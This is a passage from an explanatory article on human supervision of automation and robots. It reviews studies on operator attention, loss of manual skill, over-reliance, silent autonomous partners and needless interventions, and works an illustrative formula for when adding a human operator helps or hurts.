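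Video recordings showed that participants gave the mission their full attention 34% of the time, divided their attention 22% of the time and ignored the mission 44% of the time. Full attention declined over the first few hours and then levelled off. The long shift produced both better and worse scores than any in an earlier, busier experiment that used ten-minute sessions.

Distraction predicted poor performance only weakly. The correlation between full attention and performance was 0.37, just short of statistical significance. The best performer watched the mission 75% of the time. But the second-best spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant, and turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour. Two of the top eight performers ignored the mission for about 70% of the session.

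Frequent glances may therefore be a workable way to supervise slow machines, though Hart did not assign people to try it. Forty-two glances an hour is one every 86 seconds on average. Hart's vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, so little could go wrong in that time. The same interval would be too long for a robot on a staircase, which could tip over and fall to the bottom between glances.

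Partly automated cars raise the same question, because the driver must watch the road while the software drives. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often, and studies disagreed about whether supervising the car was less demanding than driving it.

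### Taking over cold

An operator who notices the failure in time may still handle it badly. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much control they had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

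Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis that looked for this pattern across 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, where +1 means the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 means it falls with every increase, and 0 means no consistent direction.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
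|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better results on ordinary runs and worse results after a breakdown. The correlations measure how consistent this pattern was, not how large the losses were, so a correlation of −0.34 could reflect a delay of two seconds or two minutes.

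The pattern looked much stronger in six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. For a search robot, that is the step from marking possible victims on a map to deciding which room to enter. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments seem to have measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. It suggests keeping people involved in choosing actions, which is sensible but sacrifices some speed and accuracy on ordinary runs.

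The results of individual experiments also conflicted. In the simulated robot-arm tasks of *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, more automation always came with better routine performance, lower workload and poorer situation awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), more automation tended to come with better awareness and higher workload. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection of studies reasonable, but because they doubt such predictions, they would prefer to develop design principles by observing complex work itself.

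### Losing the skill

Manual skill fades when people don't use it. Bainbridge describes an experienced plant operator who brings the process smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After months of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. This loss of skill is worse because operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. Operators who learned the job as supervisors don't even have old manual skills to draw on.

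Bainbridge would prefer operators to take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Where that isn't possible, they need a simulator. A crude one is enough to teach basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. They can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways to investigate a problem as well as set responses. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge supports these remedies with earlier research but does not measure how much they help.

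In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" in Bainbridge's sense of a solution that makes the problem bigger, and apply it to training, procedures, design and automation, the standard tools for dealing with human error. For example, an operator who practises by driving the search robot by hand for ten minutes a day keeps the skill but risks a collision, so the practice should take place where a collision does little damage.

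### Trusting the machine too much

Over-reliance differs from lost skill because even a skilled operator may see no reason to check the software. It leads to two kinds of error. The operator may miss a victim because the software did not flag one, or follow its advice into a dead end although the camera shows a wall. The unchecked weapon releases in the four-drone experiment may be another example.

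Telling operators to check everything is a poor remedy. Bainbridge points out that engineers often install the computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person can. The operator therefore can't repeat its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge also cites a study in which computer assistance made the whole system perform worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

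Letting operators experience the software's mistakes during training is more promising. Earlier research had found that this changes how people use an automated aid, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included it, so it remains unclear how it affects their ability to take over after a breakdown. Bainbridge warns against causing extra failures during real work to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. A rescue team could therefore feed the robot a false map, but only in exercises.

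### A partner that works in silence

Automation can cause trouble even when it makes no mistakes. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) paired each of 24 students with a software partner in a simple computer game. Each pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither player could see the other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in. The software partner carried out every instruction perfectly and reported when it had finished, but told the student nothing else.

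Each student played once at each of four levels:

1. The student ordered every small action, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
2. One order covered several actions, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The student told the partner to find or deliver a colour, and the partner decided where to look.
4. The student gave one order at the start, and the partner did everything else by itself.

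Managing the partner became less demanding at each higher level, but students found it harder to know what the partner was doing or would do next. At level 4, the partner blocked the student's way into rooms far more often than at any other level, and the two spent more time carrying blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting effort. Players lost ten blocks in the experiment, five of them at level 4 and three at level 1. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose level 3 and 17% chose level 4.

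The effect on speed is much less certain. Level 3 had the shortest average time, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that level 4 was not the fastest for 83% of the students. With four levels, chance alone would give 75%, or 18 students instead of 20. The experiment shows that silent autonomy caused confusion and duplicated work, but not that the work took longer as a result.

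Johnson and colleagues blame the design, which left out almost everything the two partners needed to know about each other. They propose planning for that need when deciding what the software should do alone. They did not test this remedy, but a simple test would be to repeat level 4 with the partner announcing which colour it was fetching and from which room. If the blocking and duplication disappeared, the cause would be the partner's silence rather than its autonomy.

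### Help that nobody needed

People also step in when they shouldn't, as one overeager Carnegie Mellon operator may have done. The team's instructions may have encouraged it, since they told operators to take over whenever they saw a chance to finish a step faster than the robots. (The Birmingham switcher had the same fault from the other side.)

Boredom may have a similar effect. Hart's participants were busy for 11.4% of the session on average, about six times as much as the mission required. They found other things to do, such as creating extra searches and requesting new plans. Whether prompts to review the software's plan came every 10 minutes or every 30 made no significant difference.

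Some of that extra work was useful, since people who were more active found targets sooner and were better at destroying hostile ones. But the software tracked known targets best when people left it alone. Each additional percentage point of activity was associated with a drop of about 0.64 points in the share of time the software kept targets in view. If the relationship was causal, the 9.5 points of optional activity reduced tracking time by about six points. Monitoring the mission without intervening was associated with slightly better tracking.

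The earlier formula for rescued failures can include this kind of harm. As before, p is the robot's own success rate, d the share of its failures that the pair detects, and h the share of those that the person repairs. Now add f, the chance that the person intervenes in a run that was going well, and e, the chance that this spoils it. Adding the person changes the success rate by

(1 − p) × d × h − p × f × e

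The first part counts failures that the person rescues and the second counts good runs that the person ruins. As an illustration with invented values, take d = 0.5, h = 0.9, f = 0.2 and e = 0.5:

| Robot's own success rate | Failures rescued | Good runs spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11.3 points | 7.5 points | +4 points |
| 82% | 8.1 points | 8.2 points | about 0 |
| 90% | 4.5 points | 9.0 points | −4.5 points |
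| 98% | 0.9 points | 9.8 points | −9 points |

The same person, with the same skill and habits, helps the first robot but harms the last two, because a better robot leaves fewer failures to correct and more chances to interfere with runs that would have succeeded.

The best remedy also depends on how reliable the robot is. With a 98% reliable robot, even perfect detection and repair would leave the pair nearly eight points behind the robot alone. Reducing needless interventions from 20% of good runs to 1% would instead put the pair about 0.4 points ahead. Designers of very reliable robots should therefore focus less on better alarms and more on why people intervene needlessly. A preview of the robot's next moves might help, because an operator who can see that a strange-looking manoeuvre leads round an obstacle has less reason to stop it.

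The formula treats its five quantities as independent, but they probably aren't. A robot that rarely fails gives its operator less practice, so h is likely to fall as p rises. Trust may reduce f, or boredom may raise it. The formula also counts every failure equally, although losing a rover is far worse than losing ten minutes.

### Combinations of people and AI

The largest body of evidence on whether combining people with AI helps comes mostly from outside robotics. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI each performed alone and how well they performed together.

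On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, which is the comparison that matters to somebody deciding whether to add a person to a good machine. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the better partner working alone would beat the average combined score about 59% of the time, so the loss is modest. The combinations still usually did better than people without AI. Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate the loss. For example, Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the right number but wrongly describes the combination as worse than either partner alone.

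Results also varied around the average. MIT Sloan (2024), reporting on its own researchers' study, says human-AI combinations often fell short on decision-making tasks and showed more promise on creative ones. They were also more likely to succeed where people already outperformed the AI. That agrees with the formula and with the robot experiments at Carnegie Mellon and in Hong Kong.

Applying the 0.23 to a rescue robot would be a mistake. Choosing an answer on a screen is very different from taking the controls of an already moving machine, and the AI systems of 2023 were far weaker than today's. An average over many experiments also can't show what a person adds in the rare situations that are entirely new to the software.

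The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a later study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and AI models for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both were significantly more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making systematically different mistakes, which cancelled out when their answers were combined.

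In some robot tasks, such as examining drone photographs, several people and several detection programs could judge the same images separately and then pool their answers. Steering decisions are harder to pool, because a robot can't pass a beam on both sides, and a robot that is tipping over can't wait for a vote.
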